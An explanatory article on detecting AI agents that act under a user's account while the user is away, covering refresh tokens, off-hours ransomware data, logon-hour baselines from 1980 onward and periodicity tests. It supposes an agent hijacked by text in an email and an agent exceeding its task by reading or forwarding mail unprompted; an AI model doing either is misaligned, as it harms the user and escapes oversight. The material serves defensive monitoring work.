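# Detecting AI agents that act while their user is away

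## Why an agent acting without its user is a warning sign

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents often work with their users' accounts and permissions, and they can keep working after those users log off. Security teams have long treated activity in an absent person's account as a possible sign of theft or malfunction, and hour-by-hour profiles of account use go back to 1980. Agents complicate this practice because people want them to be able to work overnight.

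Suppose an employee logs out at 6 p.m. and goes home. At 3 a.m. the company's mail log records an AI assistant opening 400 messages under that employee's account. The log entry could look the same in six different cases. The assistant may be running a scheduled task, which starts at a fixed time or interval without a new request, such as a nightly inbox summary. It may still be working on a long job from the afternoon. The employee may be awake and giving it instructions from a phone. A thief may have copied the token, the stored credential that lets the assistant into the mailbox. An email in the inbox may contain text written to hijack the assistant, which is now following a stranger's instructions. Or the assistant may have gone beyond its task without any outsider's involvement and be opening mail it has no need to read.

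### Users, sessions and access

The employee in this example is the agent's sponsoring user, meaning the person who is answerable for the agent or on whose behalf it acts. (Microsoft uses "sponsor" for a similar formal role.) A user session is a period in which a person is signed in to a system, and it can stay open after the person leaves their desk. Session association means linking an agent's action to the user session it came from, if any.

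Agents get access to other systems in two ways. With delegated access, an agent uses permissions granted by a particular user and acts on that user's behalf. With autonomous access, the agent signs in under its own identity, and no user session is involved. This division comes from OAuth 2.0, the standard by which an application obtains limited access to a web service, either on behalf of an owner who approves it or on its own behalf (Internet Engineering Task Force, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2023), a draft of the successor standard, keeps the same division.

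The lack of a user session is a warning sign mostly for agents with delegated access, where a person signed in at some point and the log shows that person's name. An agent with autonomous access never has a user session, so the lack of one is not a warning sign.

### How an agent keeps its access after logout

Delegated access can outlive the session by means of a refresh token, a stored credential that lets software obtain new access without the user signing in again. In the mailbox example the sequence would run like this:

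1. In the morning the employee signs in and approves the assistant. The assistant's software asks for a permission called offline_access, which is an explicit request for a refresh token.
2. The identity provider, the service that checks the employee's sign-in, issues an access token and a refresh token. The access token opens the mailbox but soon expires. The software stores the refresh token.
3. At 6 p.m. the employee logs out. The identity provider notifies the connected applications, and they clear what they hold about the session. The refresh token stays valid.
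4. At 3 a.m. the software needs a new access token and sends the refresh token to the identity provider. This step requires no password, no code from a phone and no person.
5. The identity provider returns a new access token along with a new refresh token. The assistant opens the mailbox, and the mail log records the employee's account.

The standards provide for step 3. *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) describes how a logout spreads from the identity provider to other applications in OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer on top of OAuth 2.0. Under its rules, a logout should revoke refresh tokens issued without offline_access and normally should not revoke those issued with it. *Refresh Token with Token Flow (/oauth/token) Still Works after Back-Channel Logout*, a support article from the login service Auth0, cites this rule to explain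 why refresh tokens still work after a logout has ended their session. *Offline access*, in the manual for the open-source identity server Keycloak, describes an even more durable credential, the offline token, which never expires and survives both a logout and a server restart. The manual gives regular data backups as an example of its use.

Letting apps act while the user is away was intended from early on. A draft on sessions from the OpenID Foundation, the body behind OpenID Connect, already allowed for background tasks that continue while the user is offline. A proposal in the working group's issue tracker, *Standard - 3.2.1 Refreshing Token should not return id_token*, was based on the premise that a token refresh typically happens when the user is not present and has no associated user session. Users also get some notice, though few people who click "accept" will be thinking of an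 app searching their mailbox at 3 a.m. The *offline_access* entry in Graph Permissions, a reference list for Microsoft's platform, describes the permission in plain language as letting an app see and update data even when users are not using the app.

Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* lists a default refresh token lifetime of 24 hours for single-page apps, which run inside one browser page, and 90 days for everything else. The 90 days are a limit on inactivity. In *Question about refresh tokens*, Mathur (2022), a Microsoft employee answering a customer, confirmed that a token in daily use should not expire and lasts until someone revokes it. An agent that reads mail every night could in principle keep its access for years after its user last approved anything.

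Two details of Microsoft's design make a stolen refresh token more useful to a thief. Each token is tied to one user and one application, but not to one resource, so a single token can give access to everything the user has allowed the application to reach. Each use also produces a new refresh token, but Microsoft does not revoke the old one, so a copy stolen last week may still work after the real assistant has received a newer one.

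Agents now use the same mechanism to connect to outside tools. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to data and services. The protocol's *OIDC refresh token guidance* is meant to keep software from repeatedly asking users to sign in, and to keep refresh tokens away from software that cannot store them securely.

### Unusual hours, missing sessions and missing supervision

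"The user was away" can describe three conditions. One is off-hours activity, which occurs when the user or account is not usually active. To find it, a security team needs a clock and a record of when the account or agent is usually active (a temporal baseline).

The identity provider's records can usually show whether the user has an open session, which is a separate fact. Under Jones and Bradley's standard, a session can carry an ID for one browser or device. A person with a laptop and a phone may therefore have two sessions at once, and a check that covers only the office laptop would wrongly count an employee working from their phone as absent.

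An unattended run is work that an agent does while no person is watching or directing it. Such runs are hard to identify because ordinary logs don't record whether anyone was looking at the screen.

Any of these conditions can occur without the others. A hospital clerk on a one-off night shift may work with an agent at 3 a.m., with a session open and full attention on the task. An office worker who starts an agent at 2 p.m. and then goes into a meeting leaves it unsupervised at a normal hour, with the session still open. Someone who has logged out may still be following the agent's progress by text message and be able to stop it.

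Whether the user was there is also a different matter from whether anyone wanted the work done. The mailbox assistant could fall into any of four positions:

| | Someone authorised the work in advance | Nobody authorised the work |
|---|---|---|
| **User present** | The employee asks for a summary of the inbox and waits for it. | Partway through the summary the agent starts forwarding messages to an outside address. The employee can see this and stop it. |
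| **User absent** | The nightly summary runs at 3 a.m. as planned. | A thief uses a stolen token, or a hijacked agent forwards mail until morning. |

Session records show whether the user was present, but a security team needs to know whether the agent's work was authorised. An alert on absence uses the first as a proxy for the second, which works well only as long as most authorised work happens with the user present. Work can also stop being authorised partway through a session. For example, a nightly summary may begin as the employee intended and turn into something else at the fortieth message.

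### Why absence matters

One reason an agent acting without its user is a warning sign is that someone else may have the user's credential. While an employee is at the keyboard, they are the obvious person behind anything their account does. Once they have gone home, theft becomes a relatively more likely explanation. Such theft is common. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a security company's yearly review of the intrusions it investigates, traces 67% of cases to compromised identity, a category that includes stolen passwords, password guessing, phishing and stolen tokens. In 42% of cases, the investigators could establish only that someone had misused valid credentials, not how they got them.

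One of the Sophos cases shows that a thief may need little from the user. Attackers sent employees a fake login page that captured their passwords and proof that they had passed a second check, such as a phone prompt. Nearly a week later, the attackers replayed a stolen session token. The earlier approval was still valid, so the employee got no new prompt and had no chance to notice. Waves of phishing emails reached over a fifth of the company's staff before responders stopped the attack.

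An absent user also can't interrupt what is happening, whether the activity comes from a hijacked agent, an agent making a mistake, or a thief. A user who sees an assistant forwarding the wrong messages can close the program. A security team can revoke the refresh token, but only if someone is awake to do it or has written a rule that does it automatically. In a ransomware study that SecurityWeek reported in 2020, the security firm FireEye suggested that some attackers choose nights, weekends and holidays because they expect defenders to respond more slowly.

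The harm can also grow until someone returns, and from 6 p.m. on a Friday to 8 a.m. on a Monday is 62 hours. Even a single night is long enough for a serious attack. In the Sophos cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many organisations keep their accounts and permissions. Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That figure measures how quickly access changes hands, not how quickly damage follows, but it leaves little time for a person to intervene before the hand-off.

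Round-the-clock monitoring seems to help detect intruders sooner. Intruders went undetected for a median of two days among customers whose systems Sophos monitors, and five days among organisations that called Sophos in to investigate. Sophos sells the monitoring, and the two groups probably differ in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

### Ransomware outside business hours

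The best-documented evidence that intruders prefer an absent victim comes from ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. In the latest Sophos data, attackers deployed 88.1% of ransomware outside business hours in the victim's local time, and 79% of data theft also happened outside those hours. The data cover 661 cases of all types from November 2024 to October 2025, and 84% of the victims had fewer than 1,000 employees. Sophos does not state how many of the 661 cases the ransomware percentage is based on.

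In a press release, Sophos (2026) called ransomware "a firmly off-hours activity". The 88% figure needs to be compared with chance, because most of the week lies outside business hours. If attackers struck at random, 76% of attacks would fall outside a 40-hour working week (128 of 168 hours). A chart in the Sophos review defines normal working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, which makes a 50-hour week and lowers the chance figure to 70% (118 of 168 hours). The observed 88% is higher than both. Per hour, attackers deployed ransomware about three times as often outside the 50-hour week as within it, or a little over twice as often for a 40-hour week.

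Older figures show a weaker effect. FireEye's study of incidents from 2017 to 2019 found that 76% of ransomware deployments happened at weekends or between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., compared with the 70% expected by chance. Dark Reading's *Many Ransomware Attacks Can be Stopped Before They Begin* breaks this down into 27% at weekends and 49% on weekday nights. Weekends make up 29% of the week and weekday nights 42%, so only weekday nights had more deployments than chance would predict. A later analysis by Mandiant also found 76% outside work hours. That figure alone could be close to chance, but most of those deployments came in the early morning.

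The Sophos data fit this pattern. Deployments were spread almost evenly over the days of the week. In a wider set of 321 attacks of several kinds since January 2023, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., which is 17% of the day.

The evidence is mixed. Expert Insights' *More Than Half of Ransomware Attacks Hit During Holidays* (2025) describes a Semperis survey of 1,500 IT and security professionals. Among organisations that had suffered ransomware in the past year, 52% reported an attack on a weekend or holiday, far above the 29% that weekends alone would account for by chance. The survey relies on self-reports, so the investigators' dated cases probably deserve more weight.

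Halcyon's *ROC STAR REPORT* (2026), from a company that sells protection against ransomware, shows the opposite pattern. Only 17% of its alerts in February 2026 came at weekends and 9% between midnight and 6 a.m., with a peak at 7 p.m. (all in US Eastern time). But Halcyon counts alerts, while the other studies count attacks that went ahead. Intruders may prepare by day and encrypt at night, in which case an alarm tuned to the hours after midnight would catch the encryption but miss the preparation. The other studies may also overstate attackers' preference for the night, since staff may stop more attacks during the day before they reach encryption.

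All this evidence is about criminals breaking into company networks. It applies to agents to the extent that people who steal or hijack an agent's access work similar hours. It has little bearing on an agent that exceeds its task on its own.

### What an alert is worth

How far a security team should trust an alert depends on how often harmless work sets it off. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this exact:

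odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (share of malicious episodes that trigger it ÷ share of harmless episodes that trigger it)

The odds are the number of malicious episodes per harmless one, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 episodes of agent activity is malicious, and 80% of malicious episodes occur with no open user session, compared with 2% of harmless ones. Malicious episodes are then 40 times as likely as harmless ones to occur without a session. An alert on activity without a session would still be right only about 3.85% of the time, because harmless episodes are so much more common. In 100,000 episodes, it would flag 80 of the 100 malicious ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The team would check about 26 alerts for each real problem, which many teams could accept if the problem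 is someone stealing a user's email.

If employees then start giving their agents nightly jobs, so that 60% of harmless episodes have no open session, the likelihood ratio drops from 40 to 1.33, even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. The same 80 malicious episodes are now among 60,020 alerts, so only about 0.13% of alerts are correct. The rest are false positives, alerts raised by harmless activity.

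The hour of the day loses value as evidence in the same way. If 5% of an office worker's activity falls outside business hours (another invented figure), compared with the 88% that Sophos found for ransomware, the likelihood ratio is about 18. An agent that works evenly around the clock does 70% of its work outside a 50-hour week, so its ratio is only 1.25.

TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a field security chief at the monitoring vendor Exabeam, also argues that activity at 3 a.m. might be a warning sign for an employee but is not inherently suspicious for an agent. It proposes a separate baseline for each agent. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. If that forecast is roughly right, many organisations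 will have moved some way from the 2% case towards the 60% case.

A team can recover much of the alert's lost value if it knows which work users authorised. Suppose that a register of scheduled tasks accounts for 58 of the 60 percentage points. If the team excludes those tasks, the likelihood ratio returns to 40, provided that none of the malicious episodes occurred during them. But the team would also exclude an attack in which a malicious email tricks an agent during its scheduled nightly summary. If half of the 80 malicious episodes happened during scheduled tasks, the alert would catch 40 of every 100 attacks, and about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

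## Logon-hour profiles for computer accounts, from 1980 to current alert rules

An off-hours alert depends on which hours count as normal. The ransomware figures were based on one working week for everybody, but a temporal baseline can be set for a single account, so that a night nurse's 3 a.m. logon looks ordinary and an accountant's does not. Researchers worked out how to build such baselines in the 1980s, and security teams still use the same basic method. They count an account's past logons by time of day and compare each new logon with the counts.

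### Anderson's 1980 report

The method goes back to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a report by the consulting firm James P. Anderson Co. for a customer with several large computers. The customer collected accounting records from the computers every day and printed audit reports from those records, mainly to find people opening files without permission. James Anderson wanted to use the same records to find people working in someone else's account.

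Anderson called such a person a masquerader. The computer treats a masquerader who types the right user name and password as the legitimate user. But the account's owner keeps working too, so Anderson expected the masquerader's additional activity to show in the records. It might fall outside the owner's normal hours, happen unusually often, or involve unusually large amounts of data. It might also involve programs and files that the owner never opens.

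Anderson associated unusual hours mainly with masqueraders. Employees who misuse their own access tend to keep their usual hours, and he thought the total time or the amount of data was more likely to reveal them. A check of logon hours will also miss an agent that goes beyond its task during its regular nightly run, because the hour is normal for that agent.

The comparison of hours works as follows:

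1. Once a day, a program sorts the session records by user and start time.
2. The program counts how many of a user's sessions began in each part of the day. Four six-hour parts are enough for someone with steady habits, and will reveal a stranger using the account on the second or third shift. For someone with more varied hours, the program counts by the hour.
3. The program compares these counts with the user's earlier record and reports the user if the two differ too much.

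For the last step Anderson proposed a score, which adds up the squared differences over the 24 hours:

score = (A₁ − B₁)² + (A₂ − B₂)² + … + (A₂₄ − B₂₄)²

Each A is the number of logons in one hour of the user's record, and each B is the number in the same hour on the day under review. Anderson tried this on five users, using two days of logons for each, about 20 days apart, and treated the first day as the record.

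| User | Score | Flagged with a cutoff of, say, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | No |
| II | 8 | No |
| III | 107 | Yes |
| IV | 11 | No |
| V | 41 | Yes |

Any cutoff between 11 and 41 gives the same result. The high scores show only that users III and V kept less regular hours on these two days. Anderson offered no evidence that anyone had stolen their passwords. He treated a high score as a reason to check the other measures before deciding whether to investigate.

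He admitted that the score was not very elegant, and it can rise more for a harmless change in routine than for an intrusion. If a thief logs on once at 3 a.m. to an account that has never had a logon at that hour, the score rises by 1. If an employee who usually logs on five times between 9 and 10 a.m. does so between 10 and 11 instead, the score rises by 50, which is more than user V's whole score. Of that, 25 comes from the logons missing from the first hour and 25 from the new ones in the second. The formula also penalises missing logons as heavily as additional ones, although a masquerader only adds activity.

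### Accounts with no unusual hours

The main limit that Anderson identified, which no better formula would remove, is that an account normally used at every hour of the day has no "outside of normal time" to detect. He suggested checking whether such an account was also active on weekends, holidays and vacations, since a gap in any of these would restore some of the signal. If the account was active then too, he concluded, time of use was no longer a useful measure for that user.

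Anderson was mostly discussing people, but his customer's computers seem to have run automated work overnight as well. A sample printout in the report lists sessions that exceeded other limits, such as connection time. User number 61999 appears in it within the first minute after 1 a.m. every day from 3 to 9 March 1980. A person is unlikely to be that regular, so this was probably a scheduled task. Security teams can test directly for such regularity, which suggests that software is at work.

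An account that runs only at 1 a.m. is easy to profile because any daytime logon would stand out. No logon hour stands out for an agent that answers requests around the clock, so it falls under Anderson's limit.

### Running profiles in the 1980s

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, turned Anderson's proposal into a general framework in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her model kept a statistical profile of each user's past activity and compared new activity with it. One measure was the time since an account's last login, which could reveal a break-in through an account that nobody had used for months.

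*IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a working prototype that SRI built on this model with US Navy funding. The prototype, also called IDES (Intrusion-Detection Expert System), monitored one large DEC computer at SRI and tested each user session on 25 measures. Several concerned time, including the shift in which the user logged in (day, night or weekend), the hours the session spanned and the day of the week. IDES repeated its tests with every new record, so it could raise an alert during a session, whereas Anderson's program ran once a day, too late to interrupt a night-time intruder.

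People keep different hours on different days, so IDES compared working-day sessions with one profile and weekend and holiday sessions with another. Habits also change, so IDES gave old data less weight. Each day it multiplied the stored counts by 0.9862, which halved their weight after 50 days. It did this to the weekend profile only on weekend days, so those counts took about 25 weeks to lose half their weight.

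IDES gave each hour a rarity value, the negative natural logarithm of its share of the user's past activity. An hour that accounted for half of the activity had a rarity of 0.69. For an hour with no history, IDES used 6.901, as if the hour made up about one thousandth of the activity. It then combined all the measures in one test that accounted for how they usually varied together, and flagged a session if the result fell outside a range that should hold 95% of the user's sessions. If the statistical assumptions are right, the test would wrongly flag one in 20 ordinary sessions, or about 50 a day for a thousand employees with one session each. The developers planned to let administrators change the threshold.

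Lunt and colleagues repeated Anderson's warning that a time measure may mean nothing for a user who could be active at any hour, and extended it to users who work from several time zones. An administrator could switch off the measure for these users. Another option was to compare them with a group, such as everyone on the night shift. Group comparison also helped with users who logged in too rarely to have a reliable profile of their own.

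An attack could also become part of a profile. IDES updated profiles with flagged sessions as well as ordinary ones, because an unusual session was not necessarily a violation. If an administrator later found that a flagged session was an intrusion, they could restore the previous day's profile. An insider who knew about the monitoring could also shift their hours gradually until night work looked normal, and the team was still developing ways to detect this. If a thief's nightly use of an agent's stolen token goes unnoticed for a few weeks, it becomes part of the agent's baseline, even if the thief never meant to change it.

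One suggestion in the report came closer to measuring whether the user was present. People rarely logged out of desktop workstations, so the team proposed treating the time between uses of the screen lock as the session. A locked screen is better evidence that the user is away than a session that has been open for a week.

### A smoothed estimate for each hour

IDES assigned the same rarity to every hour without a history, whether the account had 10 logons on record or 10,000. A smoothed estimate takes the amount of history into account. Chiles (2017), in *Automated detection of time-based access anomalies in a computer network*, a patent assigned to the data-storage company EMC, gave a general version with an adjustable smoothing factor. With the factor set to 1, it is

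P(h) = (n_h + 1) / (N + 24)

where n_h is the number of past logons in hour h and N is the total number of past logons. Adding 1 to each of the 24 hours means that no hour gets a probability of zero. Without this, the first logon at any new hour would count as impossible.

The surprise of a logon at hour h is −log₂ P(h), measured in bits. Each additional bit means the logon was half as likely, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The table applies the formula to a 3 a.m. logon, using invented histories.

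| History of the account | Probability of 3 a.m. | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| New account with no logons | 1/24 | 4.6 bits |
| Person with 10 daytime logons | 1/34 | 5.1 bits |
| Person with 200 daytime logons | 1/224 | 7.8 bits |
| Person with 2,000 daytime logons | 1/2,024 | 11.0 bits |
| Agent with 10 calls in each hour | 11/264, or 1/24 | 4.6 bits |
| Agent with 60 runs, all at 3 a.m. | 61/84 | 0.5 bits |

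The round-the-clock agent illustrates Anderson's limit, because its surprise is 4.6 bits at every hour and no hour stands out. More data will not help, since a thousand calls in each hour would still give each hour a probability of 1/24. A new account also starts at 1/24 for every hour, but if a person uses it, the night hours become more surprising as daytime logons accumulate.

Daytime work is anomalous for the agent that always runs at 3 a.m. A run at 3 p.m. would have a probability of 1/84 and a surprise of 6.4 bits, even if its sponsoring user only wanted an extra summary after lunch.

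Surprise measures only how unusual an hour is for the account. The likelihood ratio also depends on how likely a thief is to choose that hour. If a thief is equally likely to log on at any hour, a logon by the thief is 9.3 times as likely to fall in the 3 a.m. hour as a logon by the person with 200 daytime logons (1/24 divided by 1/224). For the round-the-clock agent, the ratio is 1, so the hour provides no evidence. Even for the person, the evidence is modest. If 1 in 1,000 logons is malicious, a ratio of 9.3 raises the chance that this one is malicious from 0.1% to about 0.9%.

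Hour profiles are less useful when a person and an agent share an account, as they can with delegated access. Suppose the person's 200 logons are spread evenly over ten daytime hours. Each of those hours is then 21 times as probable as 3 a.m. If the log also records 10 agent calls in each of the 24 hours under the person's name, the total is 440 events, and a daytime hour is only 2.8 times as probable as 3 a.m. (31/464 compared with 11/464). The agent's activity hides most of the contrast that would have exposed a thief. Separate baselines for agents avoid this if the log shows which actions were the agent's and which were the person's.

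Chiles also described ways to turn the hourly figures into an alert. One adds up the probabilities of all the hours that are at least as rare as the hour in question. The person with 200 logons has never used 14 of the hours, which have a combined probability of 14/224, or 6.25%. An alert set at 5% would not go off for a logon at 3 a.m., even though none of the 200 logons came at night. Whether the alert goes off can depend on the smoothing factor. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, the same 14 hours would total about 0.7% and the alert would go off.

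The patent proposes other adjustments, such as pooling neighbouring hours so that arriving at 7:55 instead of 8:05 makes little difference. It also proposes automatically logging off the device or demanding additional proof of identity. A person working late can provide that proof in seconds, but an agent on an authorised unattended run often cannot. A nightly summary, for example, would stop until someone woke up.

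### The Berkeley intrusion of 1986

A real intrusion at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California offers a test of these ideas. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Stoll, who had a job running the laboratory's computers, and his colleagues discovered the intruder in August 1986 and spent most of a year watching and tracing him. The intruder tried to enter about 450 computers, many of them military, and got into more than 30.

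The discovery began with a 75-cent discrepancy in the laboratory's billing for computer time, according to a podcast by the software company Red Hat. Stoll found a user with no valid billing address and deleted the account. He then set his terminal to beep whenever anyone logged on. The name Sventek kept appearing, which Stoll's boss found odd because Joe Sventek was away that year, and somebody else was using his account. In *Excerpt From `The Cuckoo's Egg'*, a passage from his later book published in The Christian Science Monitor, Stoll described how the intruder had used Sventek's account to gain the powers of a system manager.

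A rule that flagged logons outside local working hours would have missed most of what Stoll's intruder did. Stoll plotted the times when the intruder was active, and most of the activity came at around noon Pacific time, in the middle of the laboratory's working day. The trace eventually led to Germany, where the intruder was working at around 9 p.m. local time.

A logon-hour profile might still have caught the intruder. Stoll warned that he could be active at any time, and mentioned being out of bed and working on the trace within two minutes of a 4 a.m. visit. A single logon at that hour could set off an alert, but someone would have had to pick it out from all the alerts about scientists working late, and a 4 a.m. logon is not very unusual at a research laboratory.

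A profile of Sventek's own hours would probably have done no better if he had kept ordinary Californian hours before he left. IDES ages its profiles by reducing the counts for all hours by the same proportion. After a year without logons, the counts would be much lower, but noon's share of activity would be unchanged, so a logon at noon would still look normal.

Measures of inactivity, such as Denning's time since last login, would have worked better. Anderson's program would also have flagged the intruder, as a side effect of saving storage. It deleted any record that went 15 days without an update and reported each new record it created, so a logon by Sventek after months away would have appeared on the security officer's list as a new record. Such checks suit this intruder's habits, since Stoll noted that he seemed to prefer stealing unused accounts to creating new ones, apparently because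 he thought new ones would attract attention.

The account was exposed because a colleague knew where its owner was, which was as useful at noon as at 4 a.m. But no log recorded this information, and the owner's absence did not prove that someone else was using the account, because a scientist on leave can still dial in from elsewhere. Absence is even weaker evidence when the user has an agent, since an employee who is away for a month may have left it running a nightly summary.

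Once Stoll knew which accounts the intruder had stolen, he needed no statistics to detect their use. Computers monitored the incoming lines for the stolen account names and paged an operator when one appeared. Stoll knew that other researchers were building systems to detect abnormal activity, but he found his own alarms simpler, cheaper and perhaps more reliable. However, they could only recognise accounts he already knew were compromised, which is easier than discovering the compromise in the first place.

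The intruder always checked who was logged on to a system and disconnected quickly if he saw a system manager. The laboratory's clocks were another obstacle to analyzing activity by the hour. System clocks had drifted by several minutes, and the clock used for the local network's records was off by several hours, so a noon connection could be recorded as an evening one.

### Elastic's rule for unusual hours

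Elastic's *Unusual Hour for a User to Logon* (2021) is a current version of the same idea. It is one of the ready-made alert rules in Elastic's software for searching and monitoring logs. Elastic last updated the rule in September 2026. The company gives two reasons for the alert: a thief may be in a different time zone from the account's owner, and unauthorised activity often takes place outside business hours. But the Berkeley case shows that a different time zone can also put the thief's activity within the owner's working day.

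The rule takes its data from Elastic Defend, a program that monitors individual computers, or from Elastic's System integration, which collects logs from servers. A machine learning job learns when each user normally logs on and gives unusual logons an anomaly score from 0 to 100. Every 15 minutes, the rule checks the scores from the past half hour and raises an alert for any that are 75 or higher.

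These inputs don't cover everything agents do. When the mailbox assistant renews its access with a refresh token at 3 a.m., it does so at the identity provider, and nobody signs in to a company computer or server, so the rule would have no logon to score. The rule would be more likely to detect an agent that signs in to a server under an employee's name.

Elastic's *Time functions* describes how anomaly detection jobs can flag activity at unusual times. The jobs learn what is usual from past data alone, and no hour is suspicious by default, so activity at 3 p.m. would trigger an alert for an account that is usually active between 3 and 5 a.m. One function models the time of day and another models the time of the week. The time-of-day function treats every day alike, and Elastic recommends the time-of-week function for people, whose habits vary more by day than those of machines.

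#### Learning periods

A new job has no past logons to compare with, which can confuse people who test it. In *Machine learning use case*, a thread on Elastic's discussion forum, sunith described copying the job behind the unusual-hour rule, giving it a month of data and then logging in several times during off-hours, without getting an alert. The replies recommended two to four weeks of data, and dozens or even hundreds of normal logins by the user being tested before trying an unusual one. The thread closed without anyone establishing what had gone wrong.

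Under the smoothed estimate, the number of logons matters as well as the number of weeks. After a month of daily logons, a person has about 20 on record, and a logon at a new hour has a surprise of only 5.5 bits, compared with 4.6 for an account with no history. Elastic's model is more elaborate, so the exact figures will differ. If a thief takes over a new employee's account, or a new agent's, no logon hour will therefore look unusual at first.

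Software updates can cause a similar gap. The current rule relies on a new version of the learning job, so Elastic recommends installing the new jobs and checking that they are collecting data and producing results before upgrading to the latest rules in version 9.4.

#### Time zones and clock changes

Elastic's time functions use UTC, which ignores daylight saving. When the clocks change, an employee who still arrives at 9 a.m. appears an hour earlier or later in the data. Elastic's *Daylight saving time calendars* warns of a burst of false positives, because the models need a few days to adapt. Customers can prevent this by giving the job a calendar of clock changes. A company with offices in several time zones may need several jobs, one for each set of clock-change rules. Australia requires three, partly because Lord Howe Island moves its clocks by only 30 minutes.

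If an agent's schedule is in UTC, its runs do not move when the clocks change, so the adjustment made for human users could make the agent look an hour early or late. Knowing whether each schedule follows local time or UTC would help in choosing a calendar for it.

Travel causes a larger error. An employee who flies from San Francisco to Munich and logs on at 9 a.m. local time appears in the log at midnight Pacific time. The Berkeley intruder, at home in Germany in the evening, appeared at noon, so the hour alone would make the employee look more suspicious than the intruder.

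#### Severity and false positives

Elastic rates the alert as low severity (a risk score of 21 out of 100). This seems about right for evidence that raises the chance of a malicious logon from 0.1% to 0.9% in the example above. On its own, the alert hardly justifies waking anyone up, but it may be useful alongside other signs. Elastic advises investigators to look at what the account did next, such as running commands or changing files, and to check for other alerts about the same user in the past 48 hours.

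The rule's documentation lists two causes of false positives: users working late and users logging in from unusual time zones while travelling. It does not list scheduled tasks or agents. Elastic also suggests checking whether the late work is allowed by company policy or is part of an approved change.

Elastic has a separate rule for the Sventek problem, *Rare User Logon*. It looks for unusual user names in the logon records, including those of inactive accounts that become active after their owners have left the organisation. It has the same threshold (75) and severity (low).

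One of the first steps Elastic recommends for the unusual-hour alert is to ask the account's owner whether they know about the activity. Stoll's suspicions about Sventek's account began in a similar way. The owner's answer may be less clear when an agent is involved, since an employee can ask for a daily summary without learning that the agent prepares it at 3 a.m.

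## Separating scheduled machine activity from human activity in network logs

A reader could spot user 61999's nightly sessions in Anderson's 1980 printout, but a modern network log holds too many events to check by eye. Imperial College London's network generated about 1.3 billion connection records a day in the winter of 2013–14. The statistician Nick Heard and his colleagues developed methods for finding the regular events in this traffic and setting them aside, which leaves a clearer record of what people did and when.

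Some logs label events by type, which can help separate human activity from machine activity. *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) uses logon records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where each event has a type, such as a network logon or a workstation screen lock. Some types recur so regularly that the pattern suggests software generates them. The study therefore used only "interactive" types, which suggest that a user was at the computer. Plain connection records lack these labels, and an agent that operates a desktop the way its user does could also generate events labelled as interactive.

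### Finding a regular period

Much automated traffic is polling, in which a program contacts a server at fixed intervals to check for changes. *Filtering automated polling traffic in NetFlow data* (Heard, Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, 2014) looked for polling by one machine at Imperial College London that had opened 2,644,780 connections over 97 days. The records showed the time and the two addresses of each connection but not its content.

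The team tested each link (all the connections from the machine to one server) separately:

1. They took the first week of activity on the link and divided it into 604,800 one-second intervals. An interval counted as 1 if it contained any connection and 0 if it did not.
2. They used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the sequence repeated at each frequency f. The result, S(f), has a tall peak at 1/30 per second if the program polls every 30 seconds.
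3. They divided the tallest peak by the sum of S(f) over all frequencies. This ratio is Fisher's g.
4. They calculated how often a random sequence would give a g at least that large, which is approximately 1 − (1 − e^(−mg))^m for m frequencies. If this probability was very small, they treated the link as automated. The period p is 1 divided by the frequency of the peak.

The test is sensitive. Random activity has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a peak 22 times the average height anywhere among the roughly 302,400 frequencies.

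Recording only whether each second contains a connection, as 1 or 0, prevents a false result that the team encountered. The machine had made 176 connections to a digital library in three bursts of a second or two, 64 and 48 seconds apart. When the team counted every connection, the test detected a highly significant period of 16 seconds, which divides evenly into both gaps. Agents produce similar bursts, so a test for regularity should count a nightly summary that opens 400 messages as one run.

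The team found periods ranging from 4 seconds to 84 minutes. Most of the regular connections went to the college's own servers, to Dropbox or to a Microsoft web page that refreshed itself. These connections made up 82% of the machine's total. The remaining 480,844 followed a much more human pattern, concentrated between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m.

This method keeps or discards a whole link, which is a problem when a person and a program share it. An email program checks for messages at fixed intervals, but its user may also click "refresh". Francesco Sanna Passino and Heard simulated this by mixing regular events with random ones. Even when only 2% of the events were regular, the test typically gave a probability of about 0.0001. A team that discarded every link with such a result could lose 98 irregular events for every two regular ones it removed.

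### Placing events on a circle

Sanna Passino and Heard's solution, published in 2020, was to classify each event on a link separately. Once the Fourier test has found the period p, an event at time t goes on a circle at the angle

x = 2π (t mod p) / p

where t mod p is the time left over after removing all the complete periods. It works like a clock face on which the hand takes p to go round. Suppose an agent checks a mailbox every 30 minutes and its sponsoring user opens the same mailbox now and then. Each minute is then 12 degrees. The times below are invented.

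| Time | Minutes into the half-hour | Angle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:07:00 | 7.0 | 84° | Agent |
| 09:38:00 | 8.0 | 96° | Agent |
| 09:49:00 | 19.0 | 228° | Person |
| 10:06:10 | 6.2 | 74° | Agent |
| 10:22:00 | 22.0 | 264° | Person |
| 10:37:30 | 7.5 | 90° | Agent |

The agent's events cluster near 84°, while the person's can fall anywhere. The mean resultant length, R, measures how tight a cluster is. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the circle to each event, and average the arrows. R is the length of the average arrow:

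R = (1/n) √[(Σ cos x)² + (Σ sin x)²]

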